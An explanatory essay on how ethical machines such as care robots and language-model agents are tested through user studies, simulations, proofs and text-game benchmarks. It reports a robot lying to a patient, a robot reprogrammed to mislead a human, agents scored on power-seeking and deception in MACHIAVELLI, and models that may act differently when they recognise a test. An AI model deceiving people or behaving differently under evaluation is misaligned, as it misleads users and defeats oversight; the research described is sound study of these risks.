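# Testing the ethical behaviour of machines: user studies, simulations, and which to run first

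## What does it mean to test whether a machine behaves ethically?

Machine ethics is the field that tries to design machines to act in morally acceptable ways. It combines computer science and moral philosophy, and its work ranges from theoretical essays on what a machine should do to robots programmed with a moral theory. An ethical machine is a robot or program with moral rules, values or learned moral preferences built into its decisions. An aircraft autopilot does not meet this definition because it weighs no moral considerations when it acts, even though its designers want to keep passengers safe. The philosopher James Moor called the autopilot an implicit ethical agent, and a machine that reasons from moral premises an explicit one. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys the explicit kind.

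Suppose a care robot brings an elderly man his evening tablets and he refuses them. The robot can ask again later, drop the matter, or notify a nurse. Keeping quiet may harm his health, but reporting him disregards an adult's choice about his own body. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson designed a program, EthEl, for this sort of work. As Tolmeijer and colleagues describe it, a human overseer enters when the patient should take the medicine, how much harm a missed dose could do, and how many hours the harm would take to reach its maximum. The program then applies principles from biomedical ethics. Even if the principles are sensible, the program may notify the nurse too early, too late, or about the wrong patient. To find out whether it does, testers must first decide what would count as too early.

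### Tests with people and tests without

In a user study, people interact with the machine or judge its behaviour. Patients might live with the care robot for a month, or volunteers might read accounts of what it did and say whether they approve. Wächter and Lindner used the second approach in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, asking 30 participants how much they blamed robots that had made decisions in moral dilemmas.

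An in situ test takes place where the machine will work and with the people it will affect, for example on a real ward with real patients and real tablets. A laboratory test takes place in a room that the experimenters control. In a simulation, a model replaces the setting, the people or both. The model is often software, but it can also be physical. Some experimenters put two robots on a laboratory floor and have one of them play the human. This is also a simulation, because nobody in the room can come to harm or object to what the other robot does. The robot playing the human is a human proxy, which is anything that stands in for a person in a test.

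"Simulation" has another sense in this literature, since some robots carry a simulator inside them. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield (2018) gave one to a humanoid robot, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) explains how it works. The robot's ordinary controller sets goals and turns them into movements. Every few seconds, a further layer called a consequence engine takes the controller's plan, predicts the resulting state of the robot and the world, and scores that state against Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm humans, disobey them or let itself be destroyed, in that order of priority. If the score is bad, the engine interrupts the plan and sets new goals. Nallur describes this as "testing the outcome of potential actions", which the robot does before it moves, but the engine is part of the robot, so a tester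 still has to check both together. If engineers test the robot in a software world copied from the engine's own model, and that model is wrong about how fast a frail person walks, the test will contain the same error and the robot will pass.

### Why there is no simple pass mark

Tolmeijer and colleagues contrast ethical machines with a thermostat, which is good if it turns the heating on below a set temperature. Anyone with a thermometer can check that. An ethical machine also has an ordinary job, such as caring for the elderly or estimating the risk that an offender will reoffend, but the moral requirement concerns how it does the job. Philosophers dispute whether objective moral values exist, and those who think they do concede that finding out what is permissible is a different kind of problem from finding a giraffe in a photograph.

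Whether a machine passes an ethical test can depend on the moral principle used to judge it, even when nobody disputes the facts. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library, HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), that applies several moral principles to one description of a situation. In one of their cases, a care robot lies to an unmotivated Mr Smith, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises more. He believes it and exercises, and his health improves. They give his false belief a value of −1 and his improved health +5. A utilitarian principle, which permits only the option with the highest total value, permits the lie and forbids the robot to refrain. The principle of double effect, which accepts harm as a side effect but never as a means, forbids the lie because the false belief is what gets Mr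 Smith to exercise. A Pareto principle, which rules out an option only when some alternative improves on it without making anything worse, permits both lying and refraining.

Tolmeijer and colleagues caution against overstating this problem. They argue that hard moral dilemmas are rare in ordinary life and that lay people and experts largely agree on most everyday conduct, so the problem stays small as long as designers confine machines to mundane decisions. That seems right for the clearest cases. Few people would defend a robot that said nothing while a diabetic went two days without insulin. But a care robot will also encounter less clear cases, and whether a refused tablet is a clear case or a disputed one depends on the drug, the hour and the patient's state of mind.

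A tester therefore needs a standard of correctness to compare the machine's behaviour with. Tolmeijer and colleagues distinguish three: lay opinion, expert opinion and the law.

One objection to relying on lay opinion is that moral judgements differ across cultures, and even people in the same country can divide evenly on abortion or euthanasia. Agreement doesn't make a view correct either, since large parts of the world agreed that slavery was acceptable until about 150 years ago. A poll about the care robot might show that most relatives want to hear about every missed tablet, but it wouldn't establish whether the robot should tell them.

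Training in ethics only partly protects experts from prejudice. They disagree on fundamental questions, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited by Tolmeijer and colleagues, found that biases in philosophers' moral judgements persist despite training and reflection. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) summarises the best-known test that relies on experts, the Andersons' ethical Turing test. A machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons' later program GenEth also learns from cases that ethicists have decided. A pass shows that such a program has carried the ethicists' judgement over to new cases, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether that judgement was sound.

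The law has the advantage of already being written down. It suits domains with their own rules, such as armed conflict, and professional codes can play a similar role in fields such as engineering. But the law allows many things that people consider wrong. Most lies are legal, yet people would be outraged at a care robot that deceived them all day. A tester can use the law to define what the robot must never do, but will need another standard for nearly everything else.

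### Testing, proving and demonstrating

A test compares what the machine does with one of these standards, case by case. Some researchers instead prove that the system meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. They may derive the result by logic, with or without a theorem-proving program, or run a model checker, a program that checks all the behaviour a mathematical model of the system allows.

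In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to verify how a pilotless aircraft chooses a plan when the rules of the air conflict. Their system ranks four principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. They verified that it chooses the plan that violates this ranking least. According to Nallur, checking four properties took four days. The proof covers every case in the model, whereas even after a thousand successful trials, the next one could fail.

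A proof covers only the model and the specification that somebody wrote. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the method presupposes a correct specification on which people already agree, and that the moral domain lacks one. If Dennis and colleagues had ranked property above people, the checker would still have certified an aircraft that followed this wrong ranking without fault. A proof also doesn't guarantee that the sensors report the world as the model assumes. Tolmeijer and colleagues therefore call for evaluation alongside proof, to establish how far a result holds outside the conditions that produced it, which is known as external validity.

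In a more recent version of the formal approach, Dyoub and Lisi write a machine's ethical decisions as fuzzy rules, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They then translate the rules into a Petri net, a graph that shows which conclusions the system can reach from which facts, and search it for four structural faults: missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. In a care robot's rule base, the search would find a contradiction if one chain of rules led from a refused tablet to "notify the nurse" and another led to "do not notify". It would miss an unethical rule that had none of these faults, such as one for notifying the patient's landlord.

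The survey's remaining category is informal evaluation, in which researchers run a few example scenarios or report that the results look reasonable (face validity). Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that this can be defensible in a paper that is mainly theoretical. It gives a first idea of what a machine does but leaves most situations untested.

### How the field stood in 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work by hand, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. They report that over half of the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, and that the rest divided about evenly between tests and proofs. Those proportions imply that about three quarters of the machines had never been tested against an outside standard. Counting the rows in their classification table gives about two thirds, or 34 of 50. The table has 50 entries because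 one early paper contributes two programs. Of these entries, 11 have no evaluation, 14 have an informal one, 15 have a test, 9 have a proof, and one has both a test and a proof. Of the 16 that were tested, six were tested against lay opinion, five against expert opinion, one against both, and four against "laws". Two of those four come from Winfield and his co-authors, whose laws are adapted from Asimov's and have no legal force.

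In the same year Nallur proposed seven axes for comparing ethical machines:

1. evaluation with user studies;
2. evaluation with simulations, a first-level check for which the argument is one of cost;
3. how the system represents actions;
4. how it represents moral values or rules;
5. whether it takes the viewpoint of one agent or of several;
6. whether it keeps learning during use;
7. whether outsiders can download the implementation.

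The last two features also matter to a tester. A machine that keeps learning can gradually change its behaviour after passing a test, though only one of the ten systems in Nallur's table keeps learning. Outsiders can repeat a test if they can obtain the software. The table lists six systems as having an open implementation, but according to the appendix, no copy could be found for two of them.

Three of the ten systems had user studies and five had simulations. The Andersons' eldercare robot and HERA had both, and four systems had neither. Nallur's definition of the first axis combines user studies with evaluation in situ, so we can't tell from a "yes" whether the people the machine would affect took part.

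At least seven of the ten also have an entry in the larger survey, and the codings often diverge.

| System | User study, per Nallur | Simulation, per Nallur | Evaluation, per Tolmeijer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderelst and Winfield's robot (2018) | no | yes | test against laws |
| HERA (2017) | yes | yes | none |
| Shim and Arkin's robot mediator for patients and carers (2017) | yes | no | test against lay opinion |
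| Dennis and colleagues' aircraft (2016) | no | no | proof by model checker |
| Cointe and colleagues' judging agents (2016) | no | no | informal, example scenarios |
| Abel and colleagues' learning agent (2016) | no | yes | informal, example scenarios |
| Armstrong's value-selecting agent (2015) | no | no | logical proof |

Much of the difference comes from the categories used. Nallur classifies work by where the evidence came from and has no column for proof, so the aircraft and Armstrong's agent look unexamined even though there are proofs about both. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify work by what the behaviour was compared with, and do not separate tests with people from tests in software.

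Neither coding fits the HERA paper well. Lindner and colleagues write that they evaluate their approach "by demonstrating by example", and they work through three dilemmas and a case of moral uncertainty. Under the larger survey's own definitions, that is an informal evaluation rather than no evaluation. Nallur groups HERA with studies in which one robot plays a human while another decides, but the dilemmas in the 2017 paper are logical models with no second robot. The paper doesn't contain a user study either, though it mentions human-robot experiments that its authors had published separately. In a companion study, *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), participants talked with HERA's robot, Immanuel, about whether a lie was permissible. The robot professed uncertainty, disagreed with whatever view the participant held, and then asked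 for reasons. The researchers wanted to evaluate how far people accepted the robot, which doesn't establish whether its reasoning was correct, because a robot can win people over with a bad argument.

The proportions in both surveys are therefore too rough for comparisons of a few percentage points, but they support the broad finding that most builders of ethical machines had tested them little. A study can also be labelled a "user study" even if nobody in it judged the machine's ethics.

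### What later work has added

In 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues found that the field had no benchmarks or standard tasks, few data sets and no consensus on the right output. They called for benchmarks for each domain, with typical cases and answers that practitioners agree on. Work from 2025 gives little sign that the field has settled on such benchmarks. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, lists comprehensive test suites for artificial moral agents, another name for ethical machines, as future work. Dyoub and Lisi start from the difficulty of setting clear standards. They also state that most work still has no evaluation or only an informal one, but they take this from an earlier publication rather than a new count.

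In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn numerical rewards, which its designers can also use to score its moral conduct. Dargasz criticises using rewards to build ethics into a machine, because attaching numbers to outcomes tends to commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that only results count, when no ethical theory is generally accepted. The criticism also applies to testing. If the designers chose the numbers, a high score shows that the agent does what they value, but not that they value the right things.

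Scores also don't show why a machine acted as it did. Suppose two care robots both notify the nurse on every day of a trial. One does so because the missed dose endangers the patient. The other has learned to report at eight o'clock, because that is when all the trial patients refused their dose. Their scores are identical until a patient refuses at noon. Dargasz builds an agent whose reasons can be inspected. It delivers parcels across a simulated bridge and follows explicit rules, such as "if a person is in the water, rescue them", ranked by priority in case they conflict. When a moral judge corrects its mistakes, the agent adds or reorders rules.

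An evaluator can then check which reason produced an action as well as what resulted from it, but still needs a standard to judge by. In the prototype, the judge is a module of rules that the programmer wrote. Dargasz thinks an agent that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly, but anyone who holds to the principle of double effect would reject that verdict.

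*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) lists five grounds for challenging the claim that a machine is moral. The machine may violate a sound ethical theory, work from false or biased information, fail to explain itself, produce the wrong outcome in practice, or leave humans no means to correct and override it. The list is a conceptual proposal that Aijaz did not test experimentally. For the care robot, a trial that only counts correct notifications would address the fourth ground and perhaps the first. A tester would have to check separately whether the robot had the right patient's prescription, whether it could tell the nurse why it called, and whether she could stop it from calling again.

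## How is an ethical machine tested in simulation, and what have such tests found?

A simulated test begins with an environment, which in software is often a floor plan divided into squares, with walls, rooms and a charging point, and a clock that advances in steps. The tester also decides what the machine can perceive. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, noticed that the builders of several ethical machines either used very simple ways of interpreting evidence or gave the machine ready-made facts. For example, Ronald Arkin's team built an ethical governor for autonomous weapons. The governor checks a weapon's planned actions against moral rules and blocks or changes them. The team assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately and wrote the necessary facts into each scenario, so its case studies tested the governor's reasoning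 but not whether a sensor could tell a soldier from a civilian.

The tester then adds a human proxy. Some proxies follow a fixed route, while others behave partly at random. *AI-Assisted Ethics* (Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program can draw the length of a simulated person's steps from a normal distribution, so that two runs with the same starting point can end differently.

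Testers run the machine in this environment, and they should also run a version that lacks only the ethical component. Suppose a care robot stays outside a bathroom throughout a trial. Its privacy rule may have kept it out, or its wheels may have been unable to cross the threshold. Testing an identical robot without the privacy rule would show which explanation is right, but builders often omit this comparison.

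To compare a run with a standard of correctness, the tester measures things such as the number of people harmed, the minutes that passed before help came, and scores for values such as autonomy. If the proxy or the machine behaves partly at random, a single run may be unrepresentative, so the tester repeats it to see how often each result occurs. If neither behaves randomly, every run from the same start will be identical, and the tester has to vary the starting conditions instead.

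### Robots in place of people

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena 220 cm long and 180 cm wide. One robot, the A-robot (after Asimov), had a consequence engine. Another, the H-robot, stood in for a human. The danger was a "hole" 60 cm square that existed only in software. The A-robot received the hole's position. The H-robot could detect and steer around other robots, but it had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

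Every half second, the consequence engine simulated about 30 moves for the A-robot, each ten seconds ahead, along with the H-robot's expected path. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a danger value of 0 for a safe outcome, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human. Standing still scores 0 for the robot but 10 for the human, and driving into the human's path scores 4 for both, so the robot chooses the collision.

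In the first trial the A-robot was alone, and it reached its goal without entering the hole every time. In the second, the H-robot joined it. The A-robot left its route and drove close enough to trigger the H-robot's obstacle avoidance, which turned the H-robot away from the hole. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not state how many there were.

The baseline runs tested the A-robot with its ethical rule on but nobody to rescue. Runs with an H-robot present and the rule switched off would have shown how many H-robots escaped anyway. Their absence leaves a small gap in the evidence, because the A-robot's ordinary route passed close to the hole and the H-robot turned away from anything in front of it, so the two might sometimes have met by accident. Accident is unlikely to explain all the rescues, though, since the plotted paths show the A-robot changing course.

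For the third trial, the researchers added a second H-robot at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield reports the results of 33 runs in a 2014 blog post, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*. The A-robot rescued one H-robot in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14 (42 per cent), although it had enough time to save one. The videos showed that it failed because of what Winfield calls dithering. It would start towards one H-robot, detect the danger to the other, turn, and lose the seconds it needed.

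He and his colleagues had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should write one. The problem they found is separate from the question of whom to save. Saving one proxy is better than saving neither, whichever one an ethicist would have preferred, and a robot that picked one at random and kept to its choice would have done better. The engine had no means of keeping to a choice, because it restarted its evaluation every half second.

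Physical robots helped to expose the range of outcomes because they never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment. These small differences determined which proxy the engine first predicted to be in danger. A deterministic software copy with a single starting position would have produced the same one of the three outcomes all 33 times.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) reports four experiments on the humanoid robot with Asimov's laws, introduced above. Vanderelst and Winfield placed two Nao robots, the H-robot and the A-robot, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with a small table at each of two positions, A and B. In each experiment they designated one position as dangerous. The H-robot could give the A-robot spoken orders. All four experiments used the same code, and the paper plots five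 runs of each.

| The H-robot | Its order | Dangerous position | What the A-robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| stood still | none | B, the A-robot's preset goal | went to A instead |
| stood still | "Go to location B" | B | went to B |
| walked towards A | none | A | blocked the H-robot, then went to B |
| walked towards A | "Go to location B" | A | blocked the H-robot, then went to B |

The four results match the order of priority in Asimov's laws. The robot protected itself when nothing else was at stake, accepted danger to obey an order, accepted danger to protect the human, and delayed obeying the order until the human was safe. The second result also shows how much the robot's passing depends on the standard used. The robot walked into danger only because it was told to, and it passed because the laws require obedience. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the laws to demonstrate their method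 and claim no special status for them.

The tests also made the human's behaviour easy for the A-robot to predict. Its consequence engine assumed that the human looks at the table she is walking to, walks in a straight line, and stops within half a metre of the robot. The researchers had programmed the H-robot to do all of this, and it moved at no more than 3 cm a second, compared with 8 for the A-robot. The rescue would have failed if a person had stepped around the A-robot.

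Unlike the earlier design, the newer engine imposes its best option only if that option scores at least 0.2 more than the next best, which reduces switching between nearly equal choices. None of the four experiments had two proxies in danger, so they did not test whether this change would stop the earlier design's dithering. The change might replace dithering with inaction, since two equally urgent rescues would have almost equal scores.

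### One line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used the same kind of arena to find out how much they would have to change to make an ethical robot behave badly. Two spots on the floor served as response buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The H-robot, again the proxy for the human, walked to one of them without information about which was correct. The other robot had that information and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. Its engine assumed that the human would follow its advice.

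For each of these five actions, the engine predicted where both robots would end up. It then scored each final position by its distance *d*, in metres, from the incorrect button:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up well away from it scores almost 1. The ethical version ranked its actions by the human's score. When the human walked towards the wrong button, the robot predicted that she would score 0.08 if it did nothing and nearly 1 if it pointed to the right button, so it waved and pointed. When she was already heading for the right button, it left her alone.

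The researchers then edited the line that defines a good outcome. When they replaced the human's score with the robot's own, the robot hurried to the correct button and ignored the human. When they put a minus sign before the human's score, it pointed to the wrong button whenever she was about to succeed and stood still whenever she was about to fail. The researchers show three repetitions of each condition.

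Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse, and that governments need to regulate robots. To tell the three versions apart, testers have to compare each one's choices with the human's interests, because all three have the same sensors, predictions and set of actions and would score equally on a test of those abilities. A pass applies only to the version tested, so it no longer holds if someone later edits the line of code.

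### A robot outside the bathroom door

Simulations with software proxies can test less dramatic conflicts than a fall into a hole, such as those that arise during a day at home. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur simulated an elderly resident living alone with a robot that follows the resident around and records daily activities, so that clinicians can look for signs of cognitive decline. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. A typical visit lasts 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. If the resident has not come out after 15 minutes, the robot can wait, go in, or leave to charge its battery.

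The home is a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and the robot can see three squares ahead but not through walls. The simulated resident follows a path and issues instructions that the researchers set in advance. One step of the clock stands for 30 seconds. The robot has three rules:

1. Do not enter a room that the resident has forbidden until the resident lifts the ban.
2. Move away when the resident says so.
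3. Do not go to the charging station with more than 25 per cent of battery left.

The program also scores every possible action on three values: autonomy, wellbeing and availability. For autonomy, an action gets +1 if the robot obeys an instruction, 0 if there is no instruction, −0.7 if it disobeys and −1 if it physically restrains the resident. The wellbeing score falls the longer the resident is out of sight, and falls faster for someone with a history of emergencies. Going to the place where the robot last saw the resident gets a fixed wellbeing score of 0.7. Availability is 1 when the battery is fully charged, 0 at 10 per cent and −1 when it is empty.

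Ramanayake and Nallur compared three robots. The first only obeys the rules. The second ignores the rules and adds up the scores, giving the battery extra weight when it runs low. The third can bend a rule for the resident's benefit, which management research calls pro-social rule bending. It finds the three stored cases most similar to its situation and retrieves an expert judgement on whether the action is acceptable. An experienced elder-care practitioner checked the stored cases. The robot also has a "character", a set of priorities rated from 1 to 10. The researchers fixed wellbeing at 9 and autonomy and availability at 3 each. The robot bends a rule only if the expert judgement and the character both support it.

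| Situation | Rule-following robot | Score-adding robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary visit of 10 minutes | stays out | stays out | stays out |
| resident never comes out | stays out | enters at step 271 | enters at step 43 |
| resident takes 20 minutes | stays out | stays out | enters at step 43 |
| resident has had three emergencies | stays out | enters at step 82 | enters at step 23 |

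In another case, the battery was almost empty. The score-adding robot left for the charger immediately. The rule-bending robot stayed near the bathroom for as long as it could, charged, and then went to check on the resident.

The rule-following robot has the worst result in the table, because it would wait outside for ever while the resident lay on the floor. The score-adding robot does little better, going in only at step 271, more than two hours into the run. The published scores explain the delay, although Ramanayake and Nallur do not work through the arithmetic. Staying out earns +1 for obedience plus the current wellbeing score. Going in earns −0.7 for disobedience and +0.7 for checking on the resident, for a total of 0. The battery counts the same either way. Staying out therefore scores higher until wellbeing reaches −1, the bottom of its scale. If disobedience had cost 0.5 instead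 of 0.7, the robot would have gone in once wellbeing fell to −0.8. The comparison between the robots depends heavily on such choices, and Ramanayake and Nallur note that they invented the scoring functions for the simulator.

Ramanayake and Nallur claim in their summary that rule bending upholds autonomy better without sacrificing the resident's good. The table doesn't support the claim about autonomy. In three of the four situations shown, the rule-bending robot disobeyed the resident before the other robots did, or when they never did. Its advantage is in wellbeing, because it would have found a collapsed resident after roughly 15 minutes in the bathroom. Ramanayake and Nallur list actions and times but don't total autonomy or wellbeing, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. They concede that the robot intruded needlessly when the resident was merely slow.

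Any robot that acts in time would have made that intrusion. At step 43 the robot has exactly the same information about a resident who has collapsed as about one who will come out a few minutes later, so it cannot enter in the first case and wait in the second. Counting the first entry as a success and the second as a mistake would hide the real question of how many needless intrusions one timely rescue is worth. The simulation has no data on how often each case occurs.

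Two other details limit what the study can show. The table lists a 10-minute bathroom visit for the resident with past emergencies, which doesn't fit with a robot that goes in at step 82, long after such a visit would have ended. The study also didn't test a robot without an ethical component. The basic program follows the resident everywhere, so it would have found a collapsed resident sooner than all three ethical robots. In the collapse case, the ethical component made the outcome worse, and only a score for autonomy could show how the resident benefited from it.

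The next version, in Ramanayake and Nallur's *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), returns to the case of the refused tablet. The simulated resident keeps postponing or acknowledging a reminder without taking the medicine. The robot can remind the resident again, record the missed dose for a later review, or alert a care worker at once. One of its rules requires an alert if the resident acknowledges the reminder and then doesn't take the medicine. The researchers varied the importance of the drug (a painkiller, a blood pressure tablet or insulin) and the number of doses already missed (none or two), which makes six cases.

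The researchers gave four otherwise identical robots different characters, defined by how they prioritised autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk they tolerated. When the medicine was insulin, all four alerted the care worker at step 10. When it was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, the robots behaved differently. Two that leaned towards autonomy and accepted some risk eventually just recorded the missed dose. The robot that put wellbeing first alerted the care worker after a second broken promise. The fourth, which valued autonomy but avoided risk, kept reminding the resident for as long as the resident refused. As the researchers wanted, character changed the robots' behaviour only when the stakes were low.

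### Scoring a smart watch in a dementia ward

A nursing home for people with dementia is harder to use as a test site. The residents may be unable to give informed consent or to tell a researcher what went wrong. Schicktanz and colleagues cite a device meant to help people with dementia wash their hands, which in some cases only made them frightened or angry. They also interviewed 20 experts in technology and care, several of whom said that these users are difficult to involve in design because their ability to communicate declines. The team proposes simulating the residents, the carers and the device together before anybody wears it.

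*Towards Measuring “Ethicality” of an Intelligent Assistive System* (Shaukat, Põder and colleagues, 2023) describes such a simulation, called SimDem. In its example, Mr Alois gets lost on the way to a medical appointment. His smart watch detects this and gives him a hint. If the hints keep failing, the watch calls a nurse, who comes to guide him. The main setting is the number of failed hints the watch allows before it calls. A higher number leaves Mr Alois to himself for longer but delays the nurse's help.

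The simulation has five residents with six appointments each and three nurses. At each step, a resident may become disoriented, with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. The watch detects disorientation with a probability of 0.5 or 0.2 per step, and each hint works with a probability of 0.2. If the hints are independent, a watch that calls after one failed hint will call in 80 per cent of episodes, and one that waits for five will call in about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). These figures ignore the chance that a passing nurse sees the resident.

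Shaukat and colleagues call their method ethical compliance quantification. The tester chooses a set of values, defines an observable measure for each, and computes the measures from the record of the simulation. Autonomy is the share of time in which no nurse is guiding the resident:

autonomy (%) = (1 − time guided / total time) × 100

They narrow justice to the allocation of staff time and measure it as the percentage of time that a nurse has free. They measure beneficence by travel efficiency, which is the time a walk should take divided by the time it took, as a percentage.

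Suppose, with invented figures, that a simulated day lasts 600 minutes and a nurse guides Mr Alois for 30 of them. His autonomy is (1 − 30/600) × 100, or 95 per cent. On a second day, with a watch that waits longer before intervening, the nurse guides him for only 12 minutes and his autonomy rises to 98 per cent. Suppose he also wandered the corridors for an hour that day on the way to a clinic five minutes away. His autonomy is still 98 per cent, because the formula counts every minute without a nurse as autonomous, even when he is lost. The lost hour affects only his travel efficiency, which drops to 5/65, or about 8 per cent, for that walk.

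In the actual simulation, residents' autonomy and nurses' free time both rose as the watch allowed more failed hints before calling a nurse. Residents without a watch's help had less autonomy than those whose watch allowed four or five failed hints. The care-home robots lacked such a comparison. However, the rise in autonomy follows largely from how autonomy is defined, since a watch that calls nurses less often reduces the time residents spend with them. The residents in SimDem always accept a nurse's guidance, and the nurses have no other work.

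The definition also fits the views of only some of the people concerned. Schicktanz and colleagues interviewed people with dementia and distinguish two groups. One would accept directions from a device but would not want it to inform anyone else. The other would accept tracking and alarms to relieve their carers. For the first group, the watch violates autonomy as soon as it calls the nurse, but the formula counts no violation until she takes Mr Alois by the arm.

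Schicktanz and colleagues, whose paper shares a co-author with the SimDem study, argue that such a simulation is mainly useful for working out the value model itself. A program will not run until somebody has stated exactly which events count as a loss of autonomy and by how much, details that a thought experiment can leave vague. They do not claim that the simulation faithfully predicts a device's effects on real residents. Choosing the best setting for a real watch would require the simulated events to occur about as often as they do on the ward, and they say that their own example falls short of this.

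### Text games

For language-model agents, the simulated environment can be text. In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, built from professionally written interactive fiction. The agent reads a scene, picks one of the listed actions and receives the next scene. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, the same choice in the same scene always leads to the same next scene, and fixed annotations describe what each choice involves, such as physical harm, dishonesty or power-seeking. The characters the agent deceives or injures stand in for real people, but they respond only as scripted.

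In each playthrough, the agent earns game points and achievements. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) also describes three measures of misconduct based on the annotations: power-seeking, ethical violations and disutility. Power-seeking is the agent's total gain in watts, money, wellbeing and influence over all scenes, averaged over several playthroughs. Ethical violations are choices that break a predefined moral rule, and there are thirteen types. With these scores, a tester can see how many points an agent gives up by behaving well. In Dargasz's simulated bridge, the trade-off is similarly between delivering a parcel and carrying out a rescue.

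The test set has 30 games, but researchers often use only part of it. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* uses only the ten games that cover the most ethical attributes, and only the ten most frequent types of violation. This gives more data on common violations but leaves out the rarest, which may matter more.

More recent work adds a separate moral judge to the agent. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the agent rates each action's strategic value from 0 to 10, and overseers rate the same actions on ethical dimensions. Over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, *Pendragon Rising*, adding the overseers cut the violation rate from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent, while the agent kept 76 per cent of the reward it earned without them. Unlike most of the robot studies, this one compares the agent with and without its moral component and measures the lost reward as well as the reduction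 in violations.

The size of the improvement should be interpreted with caution. The method requires a baseline action in every scene, and the experimenters chose the one with the fewest violations according to the benchmark's own annotations. Part of the safeguard therefore came from annotations that an agent answering somebody's email would not have. The game also lists every available action in advance, whereas a real agent has to think of the honest option before it can choose it. Finally, a model that recognises the story as a test might act differently in real use.

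### What these tests establish

All these tests compare a machine with values that somebody wrote down, usually the people who built it. Ramanayake and Nallur asked two ethicists to rate four medication robots in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and the 48 ratings average 4.1. These ratings partly measure whether a robot was true to its design, because the ethicists had instructions to consider each robot's character, its rules and the stored expert opinion. In the case of the blood pressure tablet with two missed doses, all four robots did the same thing, but the second ethicist gave them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The ethicist explained the two low ratings by saying that robots with such a strong preference for autonomy should have acted on it, even against the expert opinion.

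It is still worth checking that a machine behaves as designed, because a programmer could accidentally make a mistake like the misplaced minus sign that turned a helpful robot into a saboteur. A tester can also make the results depend less on the builder's values. Shaukat and colleagues score what a device does, not how it decides, so they can apply several rankings of values to the same simulated behaviour and see whether the verdict changes. A watch that does well under all of them is a better candidate than one that does well only under its maker's ranking.

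Simulation can also show the combined effect of a set of rules, which the builder may not have worked out in advance. In one case, a resident refused a painkiller after missing two earlier doses. The experts advised the medication robot to record the refusal, but in the version with moderate priorities, its wellbeing constraint ruled that out, and its autonomy constraint prevented it from alerting the care worker. Each constraint is reasonable alone, but together they left the robot able only to remind the resident again, which it did repeatedly. One ethicist gave this behaviour a 2, the lowest of all the ratings.

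Like the dithering e-puck, this robot failed in a way that nobody had written into its rules. The researchers found the failure only because that combination of drug and missed doses was one of the six they simulated. They did not test the combinations that would arise in a home where residents also hide tablets, take double doses or share tablets with a neighbour.

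## What does it show if a machine resolves a moral dilemma?

Many builders of ethical machines give the machine one hard case and report what it chose, without trying to cover the situations that a real home would produce. Nallur found that simulating a dilemma was the most popular way to evaluate an ethical machine, and he lists four dilemmas in common use.

The most popular dilemma is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five men working on the track, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to sacrifice itself to save an object from a fire, without knowing how much the object matters to its owner. Stuart Armstrong's cake or death is a choice between baking a cake and killing someone. Any person can see the right answer, but Armstrong showed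 that an agent that is still selecting its values can manipulate them to avoid hard choices, and so keep arriving at the wrong answer. In the lying dilemma, Mr Smith's care robot deceives him to make him exercise.

These cases test different things. The trolley problem and the lying dilemma set moral principles against each other. In the burning room, the robot lacks a fact that the owner could supply if there were time. Cake or death tests whether a machine's method of acquiring values works at all.

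### The burning room as arithmetic

To test a program on a dilemma, somebody has to restate the dilemma as a problem the program can solve. David Abel and colleagues, who proposed the burning room in 2016, used a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a list of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each result. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot directly see which state it is in. Nallur describes the ethical principle as a hidden part of the environment that the agent has to learn about.

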